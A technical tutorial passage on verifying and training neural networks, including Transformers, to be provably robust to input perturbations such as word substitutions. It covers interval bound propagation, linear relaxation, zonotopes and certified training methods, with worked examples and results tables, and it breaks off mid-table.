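Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound through every operation in turn. An affine layer computes weighted sums, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. To find the lowest possible y, the verifier uses the lower bound of xᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. For the highest y it does the reverse.

For example, suppose a is in [0.1, 0.15] and b is in [0.1, 0.25]. The lowest value of 2a − b is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the highest is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The verifier then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU never decreases when its input increases, the verifier can apply it to both ends, which gives [0, 0.2].

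Attention also multiplies uncertain values by each other. An affine layer multiplies an uncertain input by a fixed weight, but the attention score q·k multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the text. The product of two intervals reaches its minimum and maximum at their endpoints, so the verifier computes the four endpoint products and keeps the lowest and the highest. If one coordinate of q lies in [−1, 2] and the matching coordinate of k lies in [1, 3], the four products are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the bounds are [−3, 6]. To bound the whole dot product, the verifier adds up the lower bounds of all the coordinates, and does the same for the upper bounds.

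Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. The weight at position i is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Writing lⱼ and uⱼ for the bounds on score j, this gives:

highest weight at i = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + Σ exp(lⱼ)), summing over all j ≠ i

Swapping the bounds gives the lowest weight. With two scores in [0, 1], each weight lies between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731.

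### When the same variable occurs twice

Each step above gives the exact range of its output if its inputs can vary independently. In a network they usually can't, because many neurons depend on the same words. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables.

The earlier example has this problem as soon as we add another layer. Let h = ReLU(2a − b), and suppose the next neuron computes h − 2a. The intervals for h and 2a are [0, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.3], so IBP gives [−0.3, 0]. But h is large only when 2a is also large, so the true range is [−0.25, −0.1], half as wide. If h − 2a were the loss, with negative values for correct predictions, the network would be robust but IBP would fail to certify it.

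IBP loses precision on softmax in the same way. The two attention weights must add up to 1, but their separate intervals allow totals from 0.538 to 1.462. If the values at the two positions are fixed at 10 and 12, attention returns a weighted average of them, which lies between 10.54 and 11.46 for the permitted scores. IBP multiplies each value by its own interval of weights, adds the results, and returns [5.92, 16.08]. The next layer receives this much wider range, so the error compounds with depth.

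### Linear relaxation

A verifier can avoid part of this loss by storing each bound as a linear function of earlier values, whereas IBP stores only numbers. If it has an upper bound on h as a linear function of a and b, it can cancel terms before substituting numeric bounds for a and b.

ReLU is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. When the input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

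ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, z = 2a − b has the range [−0.05, 0.2], so the upper line is 0.8z + 0.04. A common rule sets α to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Here α is 1, so the lower line is z.

The verifier now works backwards from the output. To bound h − 2a from above, it replaces h with its upper line:

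h − 2a ≤ 0.8(2a − b) + 0.04 − 2a = −0.4a − 0.8b + 0.04

Most of a cancels. The right-hand side is highest when a and b are both 0.1, which gives −0.08. For the lower bound, h ≥ 2a − b gives h − 2a ≥ −b ≥ −0.25. The result is [−0.25, −0.08], which is close to the true range and proves that the output is negative.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the input remains. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, did this for feed-forward networks. The final step depends on the shape of the input region. For a box, the verifier obtains the highest value of w·x + b by picking the upper end of an input's interval if its coefficient is positive and the lower end if it is negative. For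 a ball of radius ε around the original input x₀, the highest value is w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm dual to the one that defines the ball. For Euclidean distance, both norms are the same.

### Queries, keys and the first Transformer verifier

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this approach to attention. The main difficulty was the product of a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k. On a graph, the product is a saddle-shaped surface, and Shi and colleagues enclosed it between two planes. With q in [q_L, q_U] and k in [k_L, k_U], the planes are:

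k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L ≤ qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

Both inequalities come from multiplying two nonnegative numbers. For instance, the lower plane follows from (q − q_L)(k − k_L) ≥ 0. For softmax, Shi and colleagues first bounded the exponentials, then their sum, then the reciprocal of the sum, and then the final product.

Attention also makes backward substitution expensive, since every output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues used a forward calculation inside attention layers, which writes each value directly as a linear function of the words that may change, and a backward one elsewhere. This reduced the work by a factor proportional to the length of the text, provided that few words change. On small SST classifiers, with one word's embedding free to move by a Euclidean distance, the methods compared as follows:

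| Method | Average certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The certified radius is the largest distance that an embedding can move, in any direction, with the verifier still proving that the prediction stays the same. A binary search finds it. Shi and colleagues also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would actually change the prediction, which gives an upper limit on the radius. Their main SST models had one to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. Averages over ten test sentences were:

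| Layers | IBP | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The IBP radius shrinks by a factor of more than 500 with each added layer, although the distance to the nearest damaging word hardly changes. Linear relaxation gives a much larger radius, but it also weakens with depth. In three-layer models trained on Yelp reviews, its radius was only 7% of the distance to the nearest damaging word.

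In the Transformers they verified, Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, a step that rescales each position's vector, because this made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. Several later verifiers use the same simplification. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

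Radii are useful for comparing verifiers on the same network, but they are a poor measure of robustness to synonyms. A ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, or none apart from the original, and a good synonym may lie well outside it. Certifying the network against a list of substitutes is a more direct way to check robustness to changes in the text.

### Automatic bounds and a substitution budget

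Each new architecture originally needed its own hand-derived verifier. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this need with a software library called auto_LiRPA. The library represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, much as PyTorch does when it computes gradients. The algorithm starts at the output with a coefficient of 1. It then replaces one operation at a time with linear bounds in terms of that operation's inputs, and adds the resulting coefficients to those of the inputs. It processes a node only after all the nodes that depend on it, so contributions from different paths add up and can cancel. At the end, only the coefficients of the network's inputs remain.

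The lines around a ReLU and the planes around a product depend on the ranges of their inputs, so the verifier must compute these ranges first. Running a separate backward pass for each range gives tight results but takes a long time. It is faster to compute the inner ranges with a forward linear calculation or with IBP, and to use a backward pass only for the final output. Xu and colleagues call the version with IBP "IBP+Backward".

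The library also handles a budget on substitutions. After the backward pass, the lower bound on the margin (the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score) has the form b + w₁·e₁ + … + wₙ·eₙ, where eᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i. Each word contributes a separate term, so the verifier can find the worst permitted combination without listing them all. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i words with j of them replaced. Then:

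g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j) + wᵢ·(original embedding), g(i−1, j−1) + lowest wᵢ·(substitute's embedding) }

The first option keeps word i and the second replaces it. With a budget of δ, the answer is the lowest g(n, j) for j from 0 to δ. This is dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems.

Suppose b = −0.5 and a three-word text has these contributions:

| Word | Original | Lowest substitute |
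|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The bound for the original text is 0.7. With one substitution, changing the third word lowers the bound the most, to 0.2, so the prediction is still certified. With two, the first word changes as well and the bound drops to −0.1, so the verifier can no longer certify the prediction. If IBP supplied the inner ranges, they still allow every word to change at once, and the limit on substitutions tightens only this last step.

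Xu and colleagues compared the methods on a Transformer that had 82.0% normal accuracy on SST2 and no robust training. IBP certified 0.6% of the test sentences with a budget of either one or six substitutions. A forward calculation followed by a backward pass certified 65.0% with a budget of one and 38.7% with a budget of six. The same method certified none of the sentences for a normally trained LSTM, so tighter bounds do not always make a network certifiable without robust training.

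### Zonotopes

Another way to keep track of shared variables is to give each source of uncertainty a name. A zonotope describes every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols ε₁, ε₂, and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the running example:

a = 0.125 + 0.025ε₁

b = 0.175 + 0.075ε₂

2a − b = 0.075 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.075ε₂

The last line is exact, as are all affine operations on zonotopes. At a non-linear operation, the verifier adds a new symbol to cover the approximation error. *Cert-RNN*, a verifier for recurrent networks, also works this way. For ReLU, the usual construction encloses the curve between two parallel lines, here 0.8z and 0.8z + 0.04, and gives:

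h = 0.08 + 0.04ε₁ − 0.06ε₂ + 0.02ε₃

h − 2a = −0.17 − 0.01ε₁ − 0.06ε₂ + 0.02ε₃

Most of ε₁ has cancelled, as most of a did under linear relaxation. The range is −0.17 plus or minus 0.09:

| Method | Bounds on h − 2a |
|---|---|
| Exact | [−0.25, −0.10] |
| IBP | [−0.30, 0] |
| Linear relaxation | [−0.25, −0.08] |
| Zonotope | [−0.26, −0.08] |

The zonotope is slightly looser than linear relaxation here because its two lines must be parallel, but it can be tighter on products. If a query and a key coordinate both equal ε₁, their product is ε₁², and a verifier that accounts for the repeated symbol can bound the product within [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic would give [−1, 1].

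In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) built a Transformer verifier called DeepT on this idea. Ordinary zonotopes fit boxes well but round regions badly, because every symbol varies independently. DeepT adds symbols that share a limit on their combined size, so it can also represent balls under other norms. Bonaert and colleagues reported certified radii 28 times as large, on average, as those of the best earlier method. They also certified texts in which any number of words could change to a listed synonym, in cases where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

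Memory use grows during verification because every non-linear operation adds symbols and each neuron needs a coefficient for each symbol, so DeepT has to merge symbols as it goes. Its released code needs a graphics card with at least 11 GB of memory for the faster version and 24 GB to reproduce all the experiments.

### Tighter bounds on softmax and products

Later work has mostly tightened the bounds on individual operations. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax in a single step, because errors build up when a verifier treats the exponentials, the sum and the reciprocal separately. An attention weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score. The verifier can therefore choose the slope of the bounding plane for each score separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of words.

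For two scores s₁ and s₂ in [0, 1], the method gives these bounds on the first weight:

0.466 + 0.197(s₁ − s₂) ≤ first weight ≤ 0.534 + 0.197(s₁ − s₂)

The bounds on the second weight are the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. When the verifier adds the two upper bounds, the scores cancel and the total is at most 1.07, compared with 1.46 under IBP.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested models with 3, 6 and 12 layers and hidden sizes from 128 to 512. Gains over the method of Shi and colleagues ranged from almost nothing on some three-layer SST models to a factor of 2.91 on a six-layer Yelp model, at similar running times. They also put their softmax bounds into a zonotope verifier and compared it with DeepT. For Yelp models with a hidden size of 128, the average radii (Euclidean distance, one word) and running times were:

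| Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 (5.6 s) | 0.181 (5.5 s) | 0.194 (24.1 s) | 0.216 (12.0 s) |
| 6 | 0.0056 (26.8 s) | 0.0081 (22.2 s) | 0.088 (48.4 s) | 0.078 (26.7 s) |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 (112.4 s) | 0.068 (50.9 s) |

Linear relaxation and zonotopes certify similar radii at three layers, but at six layers DeepT, which uses zonotopes, certifies a radius about 16 times that of Shi and colleagues' linear relaxation. The certified radius shrinks quickly as more words can be perturbed at once. For a three-layer SST model, GaLileo certified a radius of 0.149 when the two most fragile words could be perturbed, and 0.047 when five could.

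*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, May 2026) revisits the product of queries and keys. The planes of Shi and colleagues touch the product's saddle-shaped surface along two edges of the permitted region, and an equally valid pair touches it along the other two. Which pair is better depends on the rest of the network.

A mixture of the two lower planes sometimes gives a tighter bound than either one alone. Suppose q and k both equal x, which lies in [−1, 1]. The original plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, and the alternative becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. Their average is −1 everywhere, which is a much better lower bound, though still below the true minimum of qk = x², which is 0.

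Liu and colleagues express the better of the two planes at each point as min(s, t) = s − ReLU(s − t). They can then reuse the standard bounds for ReLU, whose adjustable slope α becomes the second plane's weight in the mixture. The fast version of their verifier, BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. The slower version adjusts all the α values by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin, and stops when the bound becomes positive.

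The tests covered Transformers with one to six layers and a hidden size of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. One word could move, with distance measured as the sum of the changes in its coordinates. At six layers, the quick version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the method of Shi and colleagues, and the slower one up to 3.6 times. At one layer, there was little difference. Average times to find a radius on SST were:

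| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, fixed rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |

The largest gains are not typical. In a smaller test on a three-layer SST model with a fixed radius, the optimised version raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter softmax bound from earlier work raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. Products are therefore only one source of looseness, and they were not the main one on that model.

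*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) uses a richer kind of zonotope that can keep products of symbols such as ε₁ε₂ instead of covering them with a new symbol. Query-key products then stay exact if no layer normalisation comes just before them, as in BERT-tiny. GPT-2 normalises first, so it needs an extra error term. The method can also require attention weights to sum to 1, but it still has to approximate softmax and the activation functions. It is meant to check whether findings about a model's inner workings hold across a set of similar inputs. In a test with sets of five paraphrases, the richer regions revealed differences between attention heads in BERT-tiny that balls around the embeddings did not.

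### Which bounds are cheap enough for training?

A training method needs the gradient of the bound with respect to the network's parameters. IBP, linear relaxation and zonotopes can all provide this gradient in principle, because they consist of ordinary arithmetic, minima and maxima, which have gradients almost everywhere. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since training requires a new bound for every text in every pass through the data.

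*Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) noted that verifying a Transformer typically took seconds, while an ordinary prediction took milliseconds. Dot products between uncertain vectors took up about 45% of the verification time. Its specialised graphics-card code made verification 2.6 times as fast on average, but still much slower than prediction. The method of Shi and colleagues took 11.38 seconds per search on the six-layer SST model above. If a single check took a tenth of that, one pass through SST2's 67,349 training texts would still take 21 hours, one text at a time. The optimised version of BuFFeT would take far longer.

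IBP takes much less computation because it stores only two numbers for each value in the network. In 2020, Xu and colleagues found that training several image networks with IBP took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training. IBP+Backward took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training when they bounded the loss directly instead of the margin for each label. They also used both methods to train a Transformer on SST2. Zhang and colleagues designed ARC-Tran for both training and verification by rewriting attention as a recurrence.

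IBP can be a reasonable choice for training, even though its radii on an ordinary three-layer Transformer were below a billionth. Those radii came from networks trained without regard to the bounds, and Jia and colleagues found that the intervals become much tighter when a network is trained to minimise them.

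## What training signal does a verifier give?

A certificate is a yes-or-no answer, which gradient descent cannot use. Suppose a verifier's lower bound on the margin between the correct label and a wrong one is −0.3. A small change to one weight might raise the bound to −0.29, but the answer is still no. The derivative of the answer with respect to the weight is therefore zero, which doesn't show which way to change the weight. Certified training uses the bound instead, because it changes with the weight.

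### From bounds to gradients

IBP bounds have gradients almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation can run from the final bound back to every weight. Where the gradient is undefined, such as at a ReLU input of exactly zero, the software uses the slope on one side.

The neuron 2a − b from earlier, with a in [0.1, 0.15] and b in [0.1, 0.25], has a lower bound of −0.05, reached at a = 0.1 and b = 0.25. The derivatives of this bound with respect to the two weights are 0.1 and 0.25, the inputs at that corner of the box. If a training step raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1, the lower bound rises by 0.01 to −0.04. For a single layer, these derivatives are the same gradient that ordinary training would compute on the worst corner. In a deeper network, each neuron has its own worst corner, and a single input may not match them all.

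The bound can also be written using the box's centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each coordinate. An affine layer with weights W and bias b has outputs centred on Wμ + b, with radius |W|r. Here the output's centre is 0.075 and its radius is 0.125. Training can raise the lower bound by moving the output's centre up or by shrinking the weights that multiply wide intervals.

These extra calculations are manageable. Jia and colleagues found that certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training for each pass through their text data.

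### The certified loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the scores, and it increases whenever a wrong label's score rises relative to the correct one's. We can therefore get an upper bound on the loss by giving the correct label y its lowest possible score, l_y, and every wrong label j its highest possible score, uⱼ:

certified loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ − l_y)), summing over all wrong labels j

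With two labels, a training run might change the bounds for one text like this:

| | Correct label | Other label | Worst margin | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [0.5, 2.0] | [−1.0, 0.8] | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | ln(1 + e^0.3) = 0.854 |
| After | [0.9, 1.8] | [−0.9, 0.4] | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | ln(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.474 |

The text now has a certificate, because the correct label wins even in the worst case. Cross-entropy is always positive and equals ln 2, about 0.693, at a margin of zero, so the threshold for a certificate is ln 2. With more than two labels, a certified loss below ln 2 is still enough, because every term in the sum must then be below 1.

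The derivative of the loss with respect to the worst margin is −0.57 before training and −0.38 after. Training therefore keeps widening the margin after the certificate appears, but less strongly.

Many implementations bound the difference between two scores instead of bounding each score separately. The first row of the table combines a score of 0.5 for the correct label with 0.8 for the other label, but there may be no single text that produces both. Subtracting the scores first cancels any term they share, which tightens the bound.

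### Worst-case loss and slack

The certified loss is the sum of two parts:

certified loss = worst-case loss + slack

The slack is the amount by which the verifier overestimates the worst-case loss, and it is never negative. Suppose that the true worst margin over all texts in S(x) was 0.4 before training and 0.6 afterwards:

| | Worst-case loss | Slack | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.513 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
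| After | 0.437 | 0.037 | 0.474 |

The network was right on every text in S(x) throughout. About four fifths of the improvement came from lower slack, so the network mainly became easier to verify. The gradient does not separate slack from the rest of the loss, and training lowers whichever part responds more to a change in the weights. Certified accuracy can therefore rise a lot while exhaustive accuracy rises only a little. In the ARC experiment described earlier, for example, the normally trained LSTM had far more room to improve its certified accuracy than its exhaustive accuracy.

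Jia and colleagues measured one source of slack, the width of the boxes around words and their substitutes. They scaled each coordinate by its spread across the vocabulary, then compared the boxes before and after the trainable layer that transforms the word vectors. In a convolutional network, the layer shrank the box for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes with certified training, compared with 54.5% with normal training.

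Reducing slack restricts what the network can compute. Intervals stay narrow if weights are small and few ReLUs can switch between on and off. At the extreme, a network that ignores its input has no slack, but it gives every text the same label. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, describe the conflict between low slack and accuracy in terms of the centre and radius of the output box. In the two-label example, training lowered the highest value of the other label's score minus the correct label's from 0.3 to −0.5. The change in the centre accounts for 0.25 of this drop and the change in the radius for 0.55. Improving the centre usually makes predictions more accurate, but shrinking the radius requires the network to disregard some detail in its input.

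In experiments by Jia and colleagues, certified training lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on new, unperturbed IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. Even on its unperturbed training reviews, the certified network reached only 86%, below the normally trained network's 89% on new ones. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. These results suggest that the training objective itself prevented a closer fit, and that the network was not overfitting.

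Some loss of accuracy may come from robustness itself and would remain even with a perfect verifier. Image experiments give a rough idea of how large this share is. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.3% with ordinary training, 88.7% with training on attacks that changed each colour value by up to 2/255, and 67.5% with IBP training for the same changes. Most of the loss therefore came with the switch from attacks to interval bounds. The comparison isn't exact, since attacks may miss the worst input and attack training may demand less robustness.

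### Warm-up

At the start of training, the weights are random and the output intervals are often very wide. The quickest way to lower the certified loss may then be to make the scores depend less on the input, before the network has learned anything useful from it. Most methods avoid this by introducing the certified loss gradually.

Jia and colleagues used two schedules. The first controls the weight κ of the certified term:

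training loss = (1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · certified loss

They raised κ from 0 to a final value of 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. The second schedule shrinks every word's box towards the original embedding by a factor ε, which rises from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, "movie" was at (0.2, 0.5) and its box was [0.2, 0.4] by [0.1, 0.6]. At ε = 0.5, the box is [0.2, 0.3] by [0.3, 0.55]. This smaller box contains neither "film" nor "movies", so the loss at this stage does not bound the loss on any substitution. Training on it only prepares the network for the full box. On IMDB, κ and ε both rose over the first 20 or 40 passes through the data, depending on the model.

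To see whether the schedules mattered, they held one or both values at their final level from the start. Certified accuracies on 1,000 IMDB development texts, in percent, were:

| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full box from the start, κ rises | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Full κ from the start, box grows | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Both full from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

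Growing the box slowly clearly helped the convolutional network, but raising κ slowly was unnecessary and perhaps slightly harmful. In the last row, with no warm-up at all, the bag-of-words model and the LSTM lost only 2.5 and 0.5 points, much less than with a full box and a rising κ. One possible reason is that the rising κ let these networks first learn features with very loose bounds, which they then had to unlearn. The table has only one figure per setting, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

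The warm-up was essential in a harder test of memory, where an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same while every word in between could change to any other word. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences after 50 passes of ordinary training, then 50 passes in which the box and κ grew. Without the initial ordinary training, it got stuck in a poor solution.

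Later methods kept the growing box but dropped other parts of the schedule. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trace this change to Shi and others (2021), who chose the initial weights so that intervals would grow at a steady rate from layer to layer and added penalties to control how many ReLUs were on or off. Image networks then no longer needed a gradual move from the ordinary loss to the certified one, and training became much shorter.

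### Loss fusion

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than IBP, but the computation it requires grows with the number of labels. The certified loss requires a bound on the margin against every wrong label, and a backward pass must propagate a separate set of coefficients for each. With 200 labels, this takes roughly 200 times as much computation as bounding a single number.

Xu and colleagues avoided this in auto_LiRPA with a technique called loss fusion. They treat the loss as the network's last operation and bound it directly. If gⱼ is the margin against label j, and the correct label has a margin of 0 against itself, cross-entropy is:

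loss = ln S, where S = Σ exp(−gⱼ), summing over all labels

S is one number, so a single backward pass is enough for any number of labels. The logarithm increases with S, so the logarithm of an upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss.

Fusion can also make the bound tighter. Suppose that there are two wrong labels, with −g₁ = x and −g₂ = −x for some x in [−1, 1], so that one wrong label's score falls whenever the other's rises. If the verifier bounds the margins separately, both −g₁ and −g₂ can be as high as 1, and the certified loss is ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86. With fusion, the verifier encloses each exponential under the straight line that joins its two ends:

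exp(t) ≤ 1.543 + 1.175t, for t between −1 and 1

When it adds the lines for t = x and t = −x, the terms in x cancel. The bound on S is 1 + 2 · 1.543 = 4.086, so the certified loss is 1.41. This is also the true worst-case loss, which occurs at x = 1 and x = −1.

The gain in tightness is guaranteed only if both methods start from the same bounds on the margins. In practice, fusion takes these bounds from IBP, whereas the separate method computes tighter ones, so either method's final bound may be tighter. The saving in computation is more reliable. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, none of the four networks that Xu and colleagues tested fitted in memory without fusion at the normal batch size. Two fitted with batches of 12 images, but training then took about 196 and 259 times as long as ordinary training. Fusion saves little in sentiment analysis because there are only two labels.

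### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

In experiments on images, tighter verifiers are often worse for training, even though they have less slack. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with five kinds of bound and certified each network with the same bound it was trained on. They measured tightness separately, by how much each bound could certify on a normally trained network. The results below are for convolutional networks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

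| Bound | Tightness | Bound jumps as weights change | Highly sensitive to weights | Certified, MNIST (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| IBP+Backward | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2 | out of memory |

hBox passes exact linear expressions through affine layers but uses intervals for any ReLU that might be either on or off. IBP was the loosest of the five bounds and gave the best result in both columns. Across all six combinations of data and network in the paper, another bound beat it only once, by 0.7 points.

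The difficulty of training with tighter bounds must lie in the optimisation, not in a lack of good solutions. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every input that the looser one certifies on the same network. The best network for the looser bound would therefore score at least as well under the tighter bound, and a perfect optimiser would find that network or a better one.

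One obstacle is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a weight w between −1 and 1, always has a true lowest output of 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 when x = −1. For w ≤ 0, the rule described earlier gives CROWN's lower line under the ReLU a slope of 0, so the lower bound is also 1. Just above w = 0, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, and a small gradient step to raise it would increase w, even though reducing w to 0 would restore the bound to 1. IBP gives the exact bound of 1 throughout.

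Jovanović and colleagues call the other obstacle sensitivity. As the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear. With CROWN or zonotopes, the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU also depend on the weights, and these slopes multiply from layer to layer. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

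Tighter bounds still help if they do not introduce these problems. In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened the IBP intervals before every ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.4% when they added 0.01 to each side, 80.0% when they added 1, and 45.4% when they added 3. In some of the loosest versions it was 11.3% in every run, about what a network would score by answering "1" to every image. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing the jumps or the sensitivity usually made something else worse, and no repaired version beat IBP.

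Smoothing the loss has been more successful. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random shifts of the weights, estimated by sampling. The average has no jumps, and its local optima are shallower. In one comparison, training with ordinary gradients gave 91.2% certified accuracy for IBP and 90.0% for DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.9% and IBP 90.5%. The reversal supports the view that optimisation was the obstacle, although the best result improved by less than one point.

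There is also a small test on text. In 2020, Xu and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on SST2 with IBP and with two versions of IBP+Backward. One version gradually replaced the linear bounds with IBP during the warm-up, and the other kept them throughout. For a training budget of one synonym substitution, accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Normal | Certified, budget 1 | Certified, budget 6 |
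|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 78.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| IBP+Backward, then IBP | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| IBP+Backward throughout | 79.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

With a budget of one, keeping the tighter bounds throughout made almost no difference to certified accuracy. For an LSTM, it gave 77.3%, slightly below IBP's 78.2%. The methods differed at a budget of six because they had trained for different budgets. IBP ignores the budget in these networks, so the first two methods in effect trained for unlimited substitutions. The third trained for one, which made the network less robust to six but slightly more accurate on unperturbed texts.

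### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

If IBP is easy to optimise but too loose, another option is to apply it to less of the input region. SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022, first runs an attack to find an input with a high loss. It then draws a small box around that input and passes only this box through the network with IBP. The box's radius is a fraction λ of the full region's, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside that region.

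Suppose a pixel may lie in [0.3, 0.7], the attack picks 0.68, and λ is 0.25. The full radius is 0.2, so the small box has a radius of λ times that, or 0.05. A box centred on 0.68 would extend beyond 0.7, so SABR moves the centre to 0.65 and uses [0.6, 0.7]. With λ = 1, SABR is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes training on attacks. A smaller box reduces slack more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues proved that when most ReLU inputs are negative, as they observed in trained networks, the average width after a ReLU grows faster than the width before it.

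MTL-IBP, one of the methods that De Palma and colleagues proposed, is simpler still. It takes a weighted average of the loss on an attack and the IBP loss:

training loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · certified loss

In the two-label example before training, the worst-case loss was 0.513 and the certified loss was 0.854. If an attack finds a loss of 0.45, mixing it with the certified loss gives 0.652 when the certified loss has weight α = 0.5, but only 0.490 when α = 0.1, which is below the worst case. The mixture is therefore not a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's loss isn't either, because the worst input may lie outside the small box, and neither is A3T's training loss.

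An unsound training loss may produce a network that is hard to certify, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim. The verifier proves each certificate about the finished network, without using the training loss.

The final verifier can also be much stronger than the one used in training. Both methods rely on branch-and-bound, which splits a difficult case in two by whether a ReLU is on or off, bounds each half separately, and splits again if necessary. Branch-and-bound is too slow to run at every training step, but it can run for minutes on each test input. The network therefore only has to be simple enough for branch-and-bound to verify, so training can leave the IBP bounds looser.

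In practice, α has to be tuned, because the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss is not necessarily the best one. De Palma and colleagues compared training losses with the worst-case loss on CIFAR-10, which they estimated by running branch-and-bound on 100 held-out images. The best networks had training losses above the estimate for changes of up to 2/255, and below it for changes of up to 8/255. For MTL-IBP, the best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 at the smaller size and about 0.5 at the larger one.

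### How much the newer methods gain

Papers in this area often compared a carefully tuned new method with figures copied from older papers. Mao and colleagues reran the main methods with the same network, the same final verifier and systematic tuning. Their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

| Training | Normal, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Normal, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
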